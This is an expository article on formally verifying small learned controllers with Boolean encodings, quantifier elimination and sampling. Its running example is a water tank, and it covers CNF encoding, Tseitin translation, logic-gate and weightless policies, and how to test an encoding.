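# Formal verification of small learned controllers: quantifier elimination and sampling

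## What has to be shown, and what each kind of check can show

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the current state of a system to an action. A thermostat, for example, maps the room temperature to switching the boiler on or off. Engineers once wrote most controllers by hand, but now they often train them, typically by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly tries out actions and adjusts the controller towards those that led to higher numerical reward. A controller trained this way can fail in situations that did not come up during training, even if it does well in those that did. In formal verification, an engineer tries to rule out such failures by writing a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, stating a requirement, and using a program to prove that every behaviour of the model meets it.

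When the controller is small, the model can sometimes be written as Boolean constraints, which are statements about variables that are either true or false. Quantifier elimination uses those constraints to compute every state the system could reach. The main alternative is sampling, which involves running the system many times in simulation and counting the failures. Quantifier elimination on Boolean formulas is mainly used in hardware verification, and no published study seems to apply it in this form to a learned policy. The available evidence about learned controllers comes from related methods and from sampling, so it matters which method produced each result.

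### The loop and the question

A controller does nothing dangerous on its own. Danger arises in the closed loop, the controller and its environment running together, where each action helps to determine the next state and the next state determines the next action. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sets the loop out in the usual way, with a policy π that maps states to actions and a dynamics model f that gives the next state from the current state and action. Most real environments also have inputs that the controller does not choose, such as rain, a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. These are disturbances. Writing w for the disturbance, one step of the loop is

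s′ = f(s, π(s), w)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one.

The problem also includes an initial set, which contains every state in which the system may start, and an unsafe set, which contains every state it must never enter. A state is reachable if some sequence of disturbances, of any length, takes the system there from an initial state. The safety question is whether any unsafe state is reachable.

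A water tank makes a small enough example to carry through by hand. It has four levels, 0 to 3. It starts at 0, and level 3 means overflow, the one unsafe state. At each step the controller reads the level and decides about the pump. A running pump adds 1 to the level; with the pump off, the tank drains by 1. Rain adds 1, whatever the pump is doing. The level never leaves the range 0 to 3, so a sum below 0 counts as 0 and a sum above 3 counts as 3. The careful policy runs the pump only at level 0. The faulty policy runs it at levels 0 and 1. Working out the sums gives the next level in every case:

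| Current level | Careful, dry | Careful, rain | Faulty, dry | Faulty, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The faulty policy overflows after a dry step followed by a wet one. The dry step takes the tank from 0 to 1, the pump keeps running, and the rain then pushes the level to 3. This failure is slightly awkward to find by intuition because only a mixture of weather exposes it. A test with constant rain would pass, since the tank goes to level 2 and stays there, and so would a test with constant drought, where the level alternates between 1 and 2. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to automated searches for failures, notes that looking for a whole trajectory of disturbances is much harder than looking for a single bad one. Even if each step can only be rain or no rain, twenty steps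 allow more than a million weather histories.

### Stating it in Boolean terms

Programs that answer the safety question by logic need it as a formula. The vocabulary is small, and Goldberg (2024), in *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT*, gives the standard definitions. A Boolean variable x has the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). A literal is a variable or its negation, x or ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or", as in x ∨ y₁, which is false only when both variables are 0. A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, joins clauses with "and":

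(x ∨ y₁) ∧ (¬x ∨ y₂)

A SAT solver is a program that takes a CNF formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. For the formula above, it might return x = 0, y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0. For x ∧ ¬x, it would report that no values make it true.

The existential quantifier ∃ means "there is a value of". Putting ∃x in front of the two-clause formula changes what the formula is about:

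∃x [(x ∨ y₁) ∧ (¬x ∨ y₂)]

This is a condition on y₁ and y₂ alone, namely that some choice of x satisfies both clauses. If y₁ is 1, setting x to 0 works. If y₂ is 1, setting x to 1 works. If both are 0, one clause is true only if x is 1 and the other only if x is 0, so no choice of x works. The quantified formula is therefore equivalent to y₁ ∨ y₂. The two clauses are an example from *Quantifier Elimination by Dependency Sequents* (Goldberg and Manolios, 2012), which defines quantifier elimination as this task: given a CNF formula with some variables under ∃, find an equivalent CNF formula without the quantifier. The paper lists computing reachable states as one use.

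The connection with reachability is that "the system can get here in one step" is itself an existential statement. Level 2 is reachable in one step if there is some current level, some action and some weather such that the current level is an initial one, the action is the one the policy gives there, and the dynamics then produce level 2. In symbols, the states reachable in one step are those s′ for which

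∃s ∃a ∃w [Init(s) ∧ a = π(s) ∧ s′ = f(s, a, w)]

where Init(s) is true for initial states. Everything about how the system got there sits under the quantifier, and only the destination s′ stays free. Eliminating s, a and w leaves a description of the destinations and nothing else. For the tank under either policy, starting from level 0, that description is "s′ is 1 or 2". (The tank's four levels fit into two Boolean variables, so the whole statement can become clauses.)

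A SAT solver given the formula without its quantifiers would return one example of a step. Quantifier elimination returns the set of all states a step can lead to, so the next step can be computed from that set. Goldberg defines reachability over longer runs in a similar way. A state is reachable in k transitions if it is the last state in a chain that starts in the initial set and the transition relation allows every step in the chain. The quantifier covers every state in the chain except the last.

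Disturbances belong under ∃ because a safety check must assume the worst about them, and a single bad weather history is enough to make an overflow possible. Safety is the negation of the statement that an overflow is possible, so it is a claim about all histories.

### A rule for one step and the safety of the loop

Much published work with "verification" and "policy" in the title addresses a narrower question. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks from multi-step ones. Its step-wise example is a robot whose policy takes distance readings and picks forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the policy should not pick forward for any readings within a small margin of the nominal ones. Checking this requires only the policy network and a range of inputs, not a model of how the robot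 moves, so general-purpose neural network verifiers can do it unchanged. The multi-step version requires that the robot never enters a collision state from any initial state. Checking that also requires the dynamics or a conservative approximation of them.

The tank example shows how much the two can differ. "Never run the pump at level 2" is a sensible one-step rule, since the pump alone would then cause an overflow even in dry weather. Both policies obey it, but one still overflows the tank. The stricter rule "never run the pump at level 1" would have caught the fault, but it can't be derived from the policy alone, because it depends on the fact that rain adds 1 to the level. In the tank, the danger is one step ahead, but with a heavy vehicle, it may be too late to brake long before a collision.

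One-step checks can also be too strict. Suppose the next level had to be below 3 from every level, in any weather. The careful policy fails this check because a tank already at level 3 stays there when it rains. But the tank never reaches level 3 under the careful policy, and the check ignores which states can arise.

Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust to small input errors at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because the errors compound. They describe step-wise tools as the most mature class. Only three of the methods in their comparison table analyze several steps, and they report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. So to interpret a claim that a learned policy has been "verified", a reader needs to know which property the verifier checked and whether it checked single steps or longer runs.

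### What a proof covers

The closed-loop proof for the careful policy is short. From level 0 the tank goes to 1 or 2, from level 1 to 0 or 1, and from level 2 to 1 or 2. Every step from these three levels ends at one of them, so a tank that starts there never overflows, however long the run. The proof doesn't depend on how likely rain is, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the weather.

In effect, this is exhaustive testing of single steps, which can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs. Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed functions with finitely many inputs, among other exceptions. The tank has four levels and two kinds of weather, so there are eight cases. But each extra Boolean variable doubles the number of states,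 and fifty such variables give more than 10¹⁵ states. Symbolic methods such as quantifier elimination are meant to reach the same conclusion as an exhaustive check without checking each state individually.

The proof applies only to the model. If a cloudburst can add 2 in a single step, the careful policy overflows at once, because the pump is running at level 0 and the level rises to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the model's assumption about rain would be wrong. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent a robot's environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". That warning seems fair for robots, but less worrying for systems that are already discrete.

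### What clean samples cover

Sampling requires a probability distribution over initial states and disturbances, which the proof did not need. Suppose it rains in each step with probability one half, independently of the other steps. A quarter of all two-step runs of the faulty policy then overflow, so a handful of runs will probably expose the fault. If the probability of rain is instead one in a thousand, the same policy overflows in just under one two-step run in a thousand, and a hundred such runs will show no overflow about nine times out of ten.

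A clean sample therefore supports the claim, at a stated confidence, that the probability of failure under this distribution is below a stated bound. Confidence of 95 per cent means that someone who repeated the whole procedure many times would get a false bound in at most one repetition in twenty, on average. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives bounds of this type from simulated runs, or rollouts. The bounds hold for a policy produced by any method and require no knowledge of the system's internals or the form of its randomness. This is an advantage over proof, which needs a model one can reason about. However, the runs come from a simulator, and reality may follow a different distribution. The paper analyses how the bounds degrade in that case and constructs looser bounds that tolerate a specified amount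 of shift.

Sampling cannot prove that a condition holds everywhere, however many points pass. *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (2022) proves that its robot controller stays safe and reaches its goal if two learned functions satisfy certain conditions. Because the functions are neural networks, the researchers tested one of the conditions by sampling 100,000 points from the state space. Every point passed, and they still write that the analysis "falls short of a formal proof". The theorem is sound, but its conclusion about the controller is no more certain than the sampled evidence for its premise.

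A controller can also rely on both kinds of guarantee, each for different properties. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a learned policy proposes control actions to a scheme based on model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead by optimisation. A theorem guarantees that the scheme remains feasible and converges under the nominal model, whatever the policy proposes. The paper gives statistical bounds for two averages that the theorem does not cover: how often the scheme applies the proposals, and how its running cost compares with that of the full optimiser. These bounds come from test episodes with initial states drawn independently of training and model selection. They hold for the distribution of initial states sampled, and neither bounds the probability of failure. Using both kinds of guarantee this way seems sensible,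 because feasibility and convergence have to hold every time, while an average is good enough for the other two properties.

### What a single failure settles

Showing that a controller is unsafe can take much less evidence than showing that it is safe. A single dry-then-wet run in which the faulty policy causes an overflow refutes the claim that it is safe, without any statistics. The distribution of sequences hardly matters, as long as the failing sequence can occur. Stanford AI Lab's account therefore distinguishes falsification, the search for any disturbance sequence that causes a failure, from estimating the probability of failure, which requires a model of how likely each sequence is. Manganaris and colleagues stress that a falsifier guarantees nothing about safety when it fails to find a counterexample. A model checker explores every execution of a discrete model and ends with either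 a confirmation or a counterexample.

If the simulator is accurate, the recorded overflow shows that the real tank can overflow. But if the real tank's pump has a cut-out that the simulator lacks, the overflow may be impossible in practice, and somebody has to replay the sequence on the real system or a better model to find out.

Verifiers that simplify the model run into a version of this problem by design. The 2021 work on image-based controllers divides the state space into cells, computes the set of actions the network might take anywhere in a cell, and then checks whether an unsafe cell is reachable. If none is, the controller is guaranteed safe, since the simplified model includes everything the real loop can do, but if one is, the result is inconclusive. For example, if the tank's levels 0 and 1 share a cell, the careful policy's possible actions in that cell include both running the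 pump and leaving it off. The analysis must then allow for a running pump at level 1 in the rain, so it reports a possible overflow that the careful policy never causes. Splitting the cell in two removes the false alarm but adds to the number of cells to check.

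## Writing the controller and its environment as clauses

Before a solver can work on a closed loop, an engineer has to write the loop as one CNF formula. The engineer first chooses the bits that represent a state, then encodes the dynamics and the policy. Joining these two encodings produces a transition formula T(s, w, s′), which is true exactly when the loop can go from s to s′ under disturbance w. The engineer then writes formulas for the initial and unsafe sets, and finally tests the encoding, because a proof looks the same whether or not the formula describes the loop correctly.

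### The tank in eight clauses

The water tank has four levels, so two bits, h and l, can encode the level as 2h + l. The bit w is 1 when it rains, and p is 1 when the pump runs. The bits h′ and l′ are the values of h and l at the next time step.

The dynamics have four input bits (h, l, p and w) and therefore 16 cases. The plainest encoding uses one clause for each case and each output bit. At level 0, for example, with the pump running in dry weather, the next level is 1, so the next low bit must be 1. The clause for this is

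h ∨ l ∨ ¬p ∨ w ∨ l′

In this case the first four literals are all false, which forces l′ to be true. In every other case at least one of them is true, so the clause places no constraint on l′. With one clause per output bit in each case, sixteen cases and two output bits give 32 clauses.

The careful policy runs the pump only when both level bits are 0. That takes three clauses:

(¬p ∨ ¬h) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬l) ∧ (p ∨ h ∨ l)

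For the faulty policy, p is the negation of h, which two clauses are enough to encode: (p ∨ h) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬h). Swapping the policies does not change the 32 clauses for the dynamics, which is a good reason to keep the policy and dynamics clauses separate.

Joining the blocks means taking all their clauses together. For a system this small one can go further and remove p by hand, because the careful policy fixes it at every level. What remains is a rule for each next bit. The next low bit is 1 exactly when l and w are equal, a function that engineers call XNOR. The next high bit equals h if l is 1, and w if l is 0. Each rule takes four clauses:

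| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| l ∨ w ∨ l′ | if l = 0 and w = 0, then l′ = 1 |
| l ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬l′ | if l = 0 and w = 1, then l′ = 0 |
| ¬l ∨ w ∨ ¬l′ | if l = 1 and w = 0, then l′ = 0 |
| ¬l ∨ ¬w ∨ l′ | if l = 1 and w = 1, then l′ = 1 |
| ¬l ∨ ¬h ∨ h′ | if l = 1 and h = 1, then h′ = 1 |
| ¬l ∨ h ∨ ¬h′ | if l = 1 and h = 0, then h′ = 0 |
| l ∨ ¬w ∨ h′ | if l = 0 and w = 1, then h′ = 1 |
| l ∨ w ∨ ¬h′ | if l = 0 and w = 0, then h′ = 0 |

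These eight clauses reproduce all eight cases in the careful policy's half of the earlier table. At levels 0 and 2, the low bit is 0, so l′ is the opposite of w and h′ equals w. Dry weather therefore gives 01 (level 1), and rain gives 10 (level 2). At level 1, l′ equals w and h′ is 0, so the tank goes to level 0 when dry and stays at 1 in rain. At level 3, l′ equals w and h′ is 1, so the tank goes to level 2 when dry and stays at 3 in rain.

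The initial set is level 0, written ¬h ∧ ¬l. The unsafe set is level 3, which for the next state is h′ ∧ l′. Adding both to the eight clauses gives a formula that a SAT solver can satisfy only if the tank can overflow in its first step. It can't, because when h and l are both 0, h′ equals w and l′ equals ¬w, so h′ and l′ are never both 1.

### A new variable for every gate

Few policies simplify by hand like this. Most arrive as circuits, or as something close to one, with gates feeding other gates, and flattening such a nested formula into clauses can be ruinous. Take twenty pairs of variables and the condition that both variables are true in at least one pair:

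(a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … ∨ (a₂₀ ∧ b₂₀)

Multiplying out an OR of twenty two-variable ANDs gives one clause for each way of picking one variable from every pair, which makes 2²⁰ clauses, more than a million. The Tseitin translation, discovered by the mathematician Grigori Tseitin, avoids this growth by giving each gate's output its own auxiliary variable and adding clauses that tie that variable to the gate's inputs. The twenty AND gates need 60 clauses, the OR gate that combines them needs 21, and one more clause makes its output true, for a total of 82.

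| Gate with output g | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | (¬g ∨ a), (¬g ∨ b), (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) | 3 |
| a XOR b (exactly one is true) | (¬g ∨ a ∨ b), (¬g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (g ∨ ¬a ∨ b), (g ∨ a ∨ ¬b) | 4 |
| AND or OR of n inputs | one for each input, plus one | n + 1 |
| Lookup table with six inputs | one for each row of the table | at most 64 |

A lookup table stores the output for every combination of its inputs, so it can compute any Boolean function of them. A table with six inputs has 2⁶ = 64 rows and needs at most one clause per row, or 64 clauses. Rows with the same output can often share a clause, and a table that computes a six-input AND needs only seven. The worst case is parity (whether the number of ones is odd), because no two rows can share a clause. A chain of five XOR gates computes the same function with 20 clauses but needs four more auxiliary variables.

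The translated formula and the original are equisatisfiable, which means that either both have a satisfying assignment or neither does. This is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. The two are not equivalent, because the translated formula contains extra variables. With the clauses in the table, each satisfying assignment of the original extends to the translated formula in exactly one way, since a gate's inputs determine its output.

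For computing a set of states it isn't enough. A formula that describes the next levels of the tank should contain h′ and l′ and nothing else, but after the translation it also contains a variable for every gate. If F(x) is the original and F′(x, g) the translation, the original condition comes back only by quantifying the extra variables:

F(x) is equivalent to ∃g F′(x, g)

Quantifier elimination must therefore remove the auxiliary variables as well as the old state, the action and the disturbance. In a policy with hundreds of gates, the auxiliary variables will easily outnumber the rest.

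They also make it easy to negate a formula incorrectly, especially when turning a safety requirement into a search for its violation. Suppose F is a ∧ b, and F′ consists of g and the three AND clauses. With a = b = 1 and g = 0, F′ is false because g has the wrong value for its gate. The negation of F′ is therefore true, even though F is also true. The correct encoding of "not F" keeps the gate clauses unchanged and requires ¬g.

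### Policies that are nearly circuits already

The simplest policy to encode is a truth table, with one clause per row for each bit of the action. That is practical for ten input bits (1,024 rows) but not for thirty (about a billion). A decision tree is usually more compact. It tests one condition at each internal node and gives an action at each leaf, so each leaf needs only one clause per action bit, built from the tests on the path to it. As a tree, the careful policy tests h and then, if h is 0, tests l. Its three leaves give the clauses ¬h ∨ ¬p, h ∨ ¬l ∨ ¬p, and h ∨ l ∨ p. If the tests concern numbers, such as "distance below 3" and "distance below 5", each test becomes a Boolean variable, and the encoder must add a clause stating that the first implies the second. Otherwise the solver may return an assignment in which the distance is below 3 but not below 5.

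Logic gate networks are learned circuits in which every neuron is one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two bits. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) wire the gates at random and keep the wiring fixed. Each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions during training and becomes a single function afterwards. Their networks have three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. A gate needs at most four clauses, so the largest network, with 900 gates, needs at most 3,600. The networks are classifiers for credit, census and similar records, not controllers, and a SAT solver checks them for fairness and robustness. The same encoding would work for a policy that chooses among a few actions.

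Such a network takes numbers in a thermometer code, which has one bit for each threshold, set to 1 if the number is at least that threshold. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30, a reading of 25 becomes 110. Only four of the eight patterns are valid, since a pattern like 101 would mean a reading of at least 30 but below 20. The SAT encoding therefore includes a well-formedness condition on the inputs, written as clauses that make each bit imply the one before it. Categories use a one-hot code, in which exactly one bit is 1, and need a similar condition.

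Formula neural networks have larger gates. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, by Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, describes a version trained to imitate ordinary neural policies. Each neuron in this version computes the AND or the OR of the inputs from the previous layer whose learned weight is at least 0.5. A neuron with n such inputs takes n + 1 clauses to encode. The networks tested have a single logical layer of 128, 256 or 512 neurons, followed by a linear layer that gives each action a score.

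The way the state is encoded as bits matters a good deal. One option is to use a one-hot code for every variable, and another is to use a bit for each condition that already occurs in the model of the task, such as y ≤ 5 or x = y + 1. If y starts at 0, "y ≤ 5" is an OR of six bits in the one-hot code but a single bit in the second encoding. Putrich and colleagues report that using the model's conditions made the learned rules smaller by a factor of about five on average.

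*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2026) describes the most circuit-like of these policies, which use no matrix multiplication. Each controller compares every input with 63 thermometer thresholds and feeds the resulting bits into two layers of six-input lookup tables, usually with 1,024 tables per layer. Training sets the contents of the tables and the connections between them. The tables would need at most 2 × 1,024 × 64 = 131,072 clauses, or a quarter of that in the smaller version with 256 tables per layer. The well-formedness condition adds only 62 clauses per input and excludes all but 64 of the 2⁶³ patterns that input's bits could form.

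### Where arithmetic returns

Except for truth tables and single decision trees, all these policies end in a number or a comparison of numbers, and CNF has neither. In a logic gate network, the score of a class is the number of ones in its block of output bits, and the class with the highest score wins (argmax). Kresse and colleagues count the ones with a sorting network. Each comparator in the network takes two bits and outputs their OR and then their AND, which puts any 1 ahead of a 0 and takes six clauses to encode. A fixed pattern of comparators sorts the whole block, and the k-th sorted bit is then 1 exactly when the block has at least k ones. For example, the blocks 0110 and 1000 become 1100 and 1000. The first sorted block has a 1 everywhere the second does, so the first class scores at least as high. Its score is strictly higher because it also has a 1 in second place, where the other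 block has a 0.

That encoding resolves ties in favor of the higher-numbered class, because it requires the winner to score at least as high as every lower-numbered class and strictly higher than every higher-numbered one. The argmax function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, instead returns the first of several equal maxima. For a policy that runs on NumPy, the formula would therefore give the wrong action on every tie, and ties are common when scores are small whole numbers.

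Weightless controllers also count ones, with one group of output bits for each dimension of the action. During training, the controller scales and shifts the count and sometimes applies a hyperbolic tangent, which would be hard to encode in logic. After training, a small memory can store the final command for each of the n + 1 possible counts in a group of n bits. The output stage is then another truth table, and the solver does not have to handle the tangent.

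The scores of a formula neural network are harder to avoid. The score of action a is

score(a) = b + W₁φ₁ + W₂φ₂ + … + Wₙφₙ

where each φ is the 0-or-1 output of a neuron in the last logical layer, and b and the weights W are real numbers that depend on the action. Putrich and colleagues leave this sum as arithmetic and pass it to Z3, an SMT solver, meaning a solver that handles arithmetic alongside Boolean variables. A pure CNF encoding would have to fix a precision and build adders. Adding one pair of bits with a carry takes 14 clauses, so summing 128 weights of 16 bits takes roughly 28,000 clauses per action before simplification. Rounding the weights to 16 bits can also change which action wins when two scores are close. Unless the deployed policy uses the rounded weights too, the proof is then about a slightly different policy.

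In planning tasks, each action has a guard, a condition under which it is applicable, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action among those whose guards hold. In the formula, the policy selects action a if a's guard holds and, for every other action, either that action's guard fails or a outscores it. If the formula omits the guards, the policy may select an action that the dynamics cannot carry out. The state then has no successor, and the analysis misses any failure further along that path.

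*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, verifies policies that are ensembles of decision trees. Each action has its own set of trees, whose leaf values add up to a score, and the policy picks the action with the highest score. The solver, Veritas, is made for such ensembles but accepts only constraints that put each variable between two bounds. All other constraints, including guards and the effects of actions on a primed copy of the state variables, have to be encoded as additional trees that subtract a penalty when the input violates a condition. For the condition y − x = 3, there is one tree for each violating pair, such as x = 1 and y = 3. Guards can combine many conditions with "and" and "or", and a single tree for such a guard can be exponentially large, so the encoding gives each condition an auxiliary variable, as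 in Tseitin's transformation.

Penalties can cancel out when every action is penalised. Suppose unpenalised scores lie between 0 and 10 and the penalty is 10. The solver is checking whether action A can lead to a certain target. It cannot, so A's score drops from 8 to −2. If the only other action, B, is inapplicable, its score drops too, say from 3 to −7. A still has the highest score, so the solver reports a transition that doesn't exist. Jain and colleagues fix this by adding a dummy action that does nothing and always has the lowest unpenalised score, here 0, so that it beats every penalised action but no legitimate one.

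### Dividing a continuous state into cells

A tank with four levels is already discrete, but most physical quantities are continuous. Researchers usually divide the range of such quantities into cells, as in the work on image-based controllers, and record for each cell every cell the system might enter next. This produces an over-approximation, which includes every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones.

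Suppose the water level x is a real number of metres from 0 up to 4. The pump runs whenever x is below 2 and adds 0.4 per step. When it is off, the tank loses 0.3 per step. Rain adds anything between 0 and 0.2. The level starts below 1, and anything from 2.8 upwards counts as overflow. With cells one metre wide, the ranges are as follows:

| Cell | Pump | Level after one step | Possible next cells |
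|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 1 | on | from 0.4 to below 1.6 | first, second |
| 1 ≤ x < 2 | on | from 1.4 to below 2.6 | second, third |
| 2 ≤ x < 3 | off | from 1.7 to below 2.9 | second, third |
| 3 ≤ x < 4 | off | from 2.7 to below 3.9 | third, fourth |

Two bits can number the cells, as they did the levels, and the clauses now forbid impossible moves between cells. From the second cell (h = 0, l = 1), the next cell can't be the first or the fourth, which gives the clauses h ∨ ¬l ∨ h′ ∨ l′ and h ∨ ¬l ∨ ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′. Rain no longer needs a variable, because the list of possible moves already accounts for every amount of rain in its range.

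The analysis finds that the tank can reach the third cell. Since that cell contains levels above 2.8, it has to report a possible overflow. The alarm is false. Water enters the third cell only from the second, at a level below 2.6, and from there it falls by at least 0.1 per step. But the formula keeps only the cell, and with it every level up to 3. Dividing the third cell at 2.8 settles the matter. The lower part then leads to levels between 1.7 and 2.7, so nothing leads to the upper part and the proof goes through. (Five cells need three bits, which leaves three bit patterns that stand for no cell, and the encoder has to exclude those.)

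However, the analysis cannot miss a failure as long as the ranges are right. Each real step starts in a cell and ends in one of the next cells recorded for it, so every real run follows a sequence of cells that the formula allows. If the run enters an unsafe state, the cell containing that state is in the sequence, and the analysis reports it.

Weightless controllers suit this treatment particularly well because their thresholds already divide the state space into boxes on which the action is constant. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses these boxes in ReachECO, a procedure that verifies such controllers and repairs the ones that fail. ReachECO works with boxes rather than clauses. It pushes a box of states through the dynamics, encloses the result in a new box, and splits that box wherever it crosses a border between policy cells.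 The action is exact for every piece, so all the imprecision comes from the dynamics and from merging boxes that land in the same policy cell. Merging keeps the number of boxes manageable but can add false alarms, so when a merged box fails the check, ReachECO repeats the step with the boxes kept separate. Some false alarms can still remain, because for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly.

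One of the test problems is a cruise controller that must not hit the car ahead. The state is the distance p and the relative velocity v, and after a step of length t with relative acceleration a these become

p′ = p + vt + ½at²  and  v′ = v + at

with t = 0.1 seconds and a between −100 and 100 m/s². It is tempting to check p only at the end of each step. But take p = 0.1 metres, v = −5 m/s and full braking, a = 100. After 0.1 seconds the distance is again 0.1 metres, while halfway through the step it was −0.025, which is a collision. ReachECO therefore bounds all states that the system passes through during a step, as well as the states in which the step ends.

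### Testing the encoding

The most dangerous error is to write constraints that contradict each other. They then have no solution, so the solver finds no unsafe run and every property appears to hold. One test is to drop the unsafe condition and check that the remaining constraints have a solution. Kresse and colleagues did a similar check for their logic gate networks. Their method proves fairness for all predictions above a confidence threshold, and they confirmed that some input reaches each threshold, since the result would otherwise be trivially true.

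That test can miss a local contradiction. Suppose an engineer replaces the careful policy with the faulty one but leaves the old clauses in the file. The two policies agree at levels 0, 2 and 3, but at level 1 one requires the pump to be off and the other requires it to be on, so level 1 has no successor. The formula as a whole still has solutions, but the only route to the overflow passes through level 1, so the solver would report that the faulty policy is safe. A better test is to check that every state has a successor under every disturbance, which takes eight small queries for the tank. In larger systems, an engineer can at least run this query on states from simulation. The opposite fault is a gate with one of its clauses missing, which leaves the gate's output free to take either value. An engineer can find this fault by querying the solver for two transitions with the same state and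 disturbance but different next states. There should be none if the model is deterministic apart from its disturbances.

Omitting the disturbance can also let the solver prove an unsafe policy safe. With w fixed at 0, the tank under the faulty policy alternates between levels 1 and 2 and never overflows. A formula covering several steps has the same problem if it uses a single variable w for all of them, because it then allows only constant rain or constant drought, and the faulty policy is safe under both. Each step needs its own copy of w. The symptom is a state with fewer successors than expected, so counting the successors of a few states is a quick check. A stronger test is to encode the policy known to be faulty and check that the formula allows the dry-then-wet run that ends in an overflow. If the solver rejects that run, its verdict on the careful policy can't be trusted.

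Rounding errors can remove real moves at the borders of cells. If a computed range ends at 3.04 and the program rounds it to 3.0, the encoding loses the move into the cell above 3 and may miss a real failure. Lower bounds therefore have to round down and upper bounds up. ReachECO over-approximates its floating-point operations or checks that they are exact. One can test for missing moves by simulating single steps from points on each border and just to either side of it, with the disturbance at its extremes, and checking that the formula allows every recorded move. A single rejected move shows that the encoding omits real behaviour.

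Finally, the policy in the formula may not be the policy in the code. Ties, guards, rounded weights and stale constants can all cause a mismatch. For example, Kresse and Lampert normalise each input by a running mean and standard deviation, whose final values can then go into the thresholds, so thresholds from an earlier checkpoint would describe an earlier policy. A mismatch usually shows up as a counterexample that doesn't replay on the real program, but it can also hide a failure and produce no symptom. One can compare code and formula on every input if there are few, and otherwise on random inputs and on inputs chosen to produce ties or to sit exactly on a threshold. If the code compiles to a circuit, a SAT solver can search for an input on which the two differ or prove that there is none. The choice of test policy also matters, because the careful policy treats h and l alike and so would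 never reveal that someone had swapped them on its inputs. The faulty policy would reveal the swap, because it would then run the pump at levels 0 and 2.

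## Eliminating the quantified variables

The clauses for the initial set and the transition formula together form a formula F(X, Y) that describes the loop's first step. Y stands for the variables to keep, here the next state, and X for those to remove: the current state, the action, the disturbance and any auxiliary variables. Eliminating the quantifier from ∃X F(X, Y) gives an equivalent formula G(Y), which describes the image of the initial set, meaning all the states the loop can reach from it in exactly one step.

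Deleting every clause that mentions X is quick but usually leaves a formula that is too weak. In the tank example, all the clauses for the first step mention h, l or w, so deleting them would leave an empty formula, which allows all four levels. Trying each value of Y with a SAT solver gives the right answer, but with thirty state bits it would take about a billion calls.

### One variable at a time

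The classic method is resolution, which combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation. From v ∨ A and ¬v ∨ B it derives A ∨ B, because A must be true if v is false, and B must be true if v is true. To eliminate v, a program adds every clause it can derive this way and then discards all clauses that mention v.

The tank's first image takes one round of this. Setting h and l to 0 makes four of the careful policy's eight clauses true and shortens the other four to

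(w ∨ l′) ∧ (¬w ∨ ¬l′) ∧ (¬w ∨ h′) ∧ (w ∨ ¬h′)

Two clauses contain w and two contain ¬w, which makes four pairs. Two of the pairs produce clauses that are always true, l′ ∨ ¬l′ and h′ ∨ ¬h′. The other two give the result:

(h′ ∨ l′) ∧ (¬h′ ∨ ¬l′)

Exactly one of the bits is 1, so the next level is 1 or 2.

This answer is exact. Suppose the derived clauses are all true for some h′ and l′. If the rest of some clause with w is false, then the rest of every clause with ¬w must be true, so w = 1 satisfies the original formula. If the rest of every clause with w is true, w = 0 satisfies it.

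Resolution works well when a variable occurs in few clauses. If v and ¬v each occur in two clauses, at most four new clauses replace the four old ones. If each occurs in ten, up to a hundred new clauses replace twenty, and the next variable to be eliminated may then occur in most of the hundred.

### An answer with a million clauses

A small formula can show how bad this gets. Let zᵢ name xᵢ ∧ yᵢ for i from 1 to n, and require at least one zᵢ to be true. Each name takes three clauses and the requirement takes one, z₁ ∨ z₂ ∨ … ∨ zₙ, so there are 3n + 1 in total. (With n = 20, this is the condition from the discussion of gates, without a name for the output of the OR.) Eliminating z₁ combines the long clause with ¬z₁ ∨ x₁ and with ¬z₁ ∨ y₁, which replaces it with two long clauses, one with x₁ in place of z₁ and one with y₁. Eliminating z₂ turns the two into four. After n rounds, 2ⁿ clauses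 remain, and they form the multiplied-out formula that the names were introduced to avoid.

| Pairs | Clauses before | Clauses after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 61 | 1,048,576 |

Any CNF formula for this condition over the x and y variables needs at least 2ⁿ clauses, so a better algorithm would not help. There are 2ⁿ assignments that set one variable in each pair to 0 and the other to 1. No pair is complete in any of them, so the condition is false, and for each assignment a correct formula needs a clause that is false. No clause can be false for two of these assignments. The two would differ in some pair i, with the values of xᵢ and yᵢ exchanged, so a clause that is false for both could contain neither variable. Setting xᵢ and yᵢ both to 1 would then make the condition true but leave the clause false, so the formula would be wrong.

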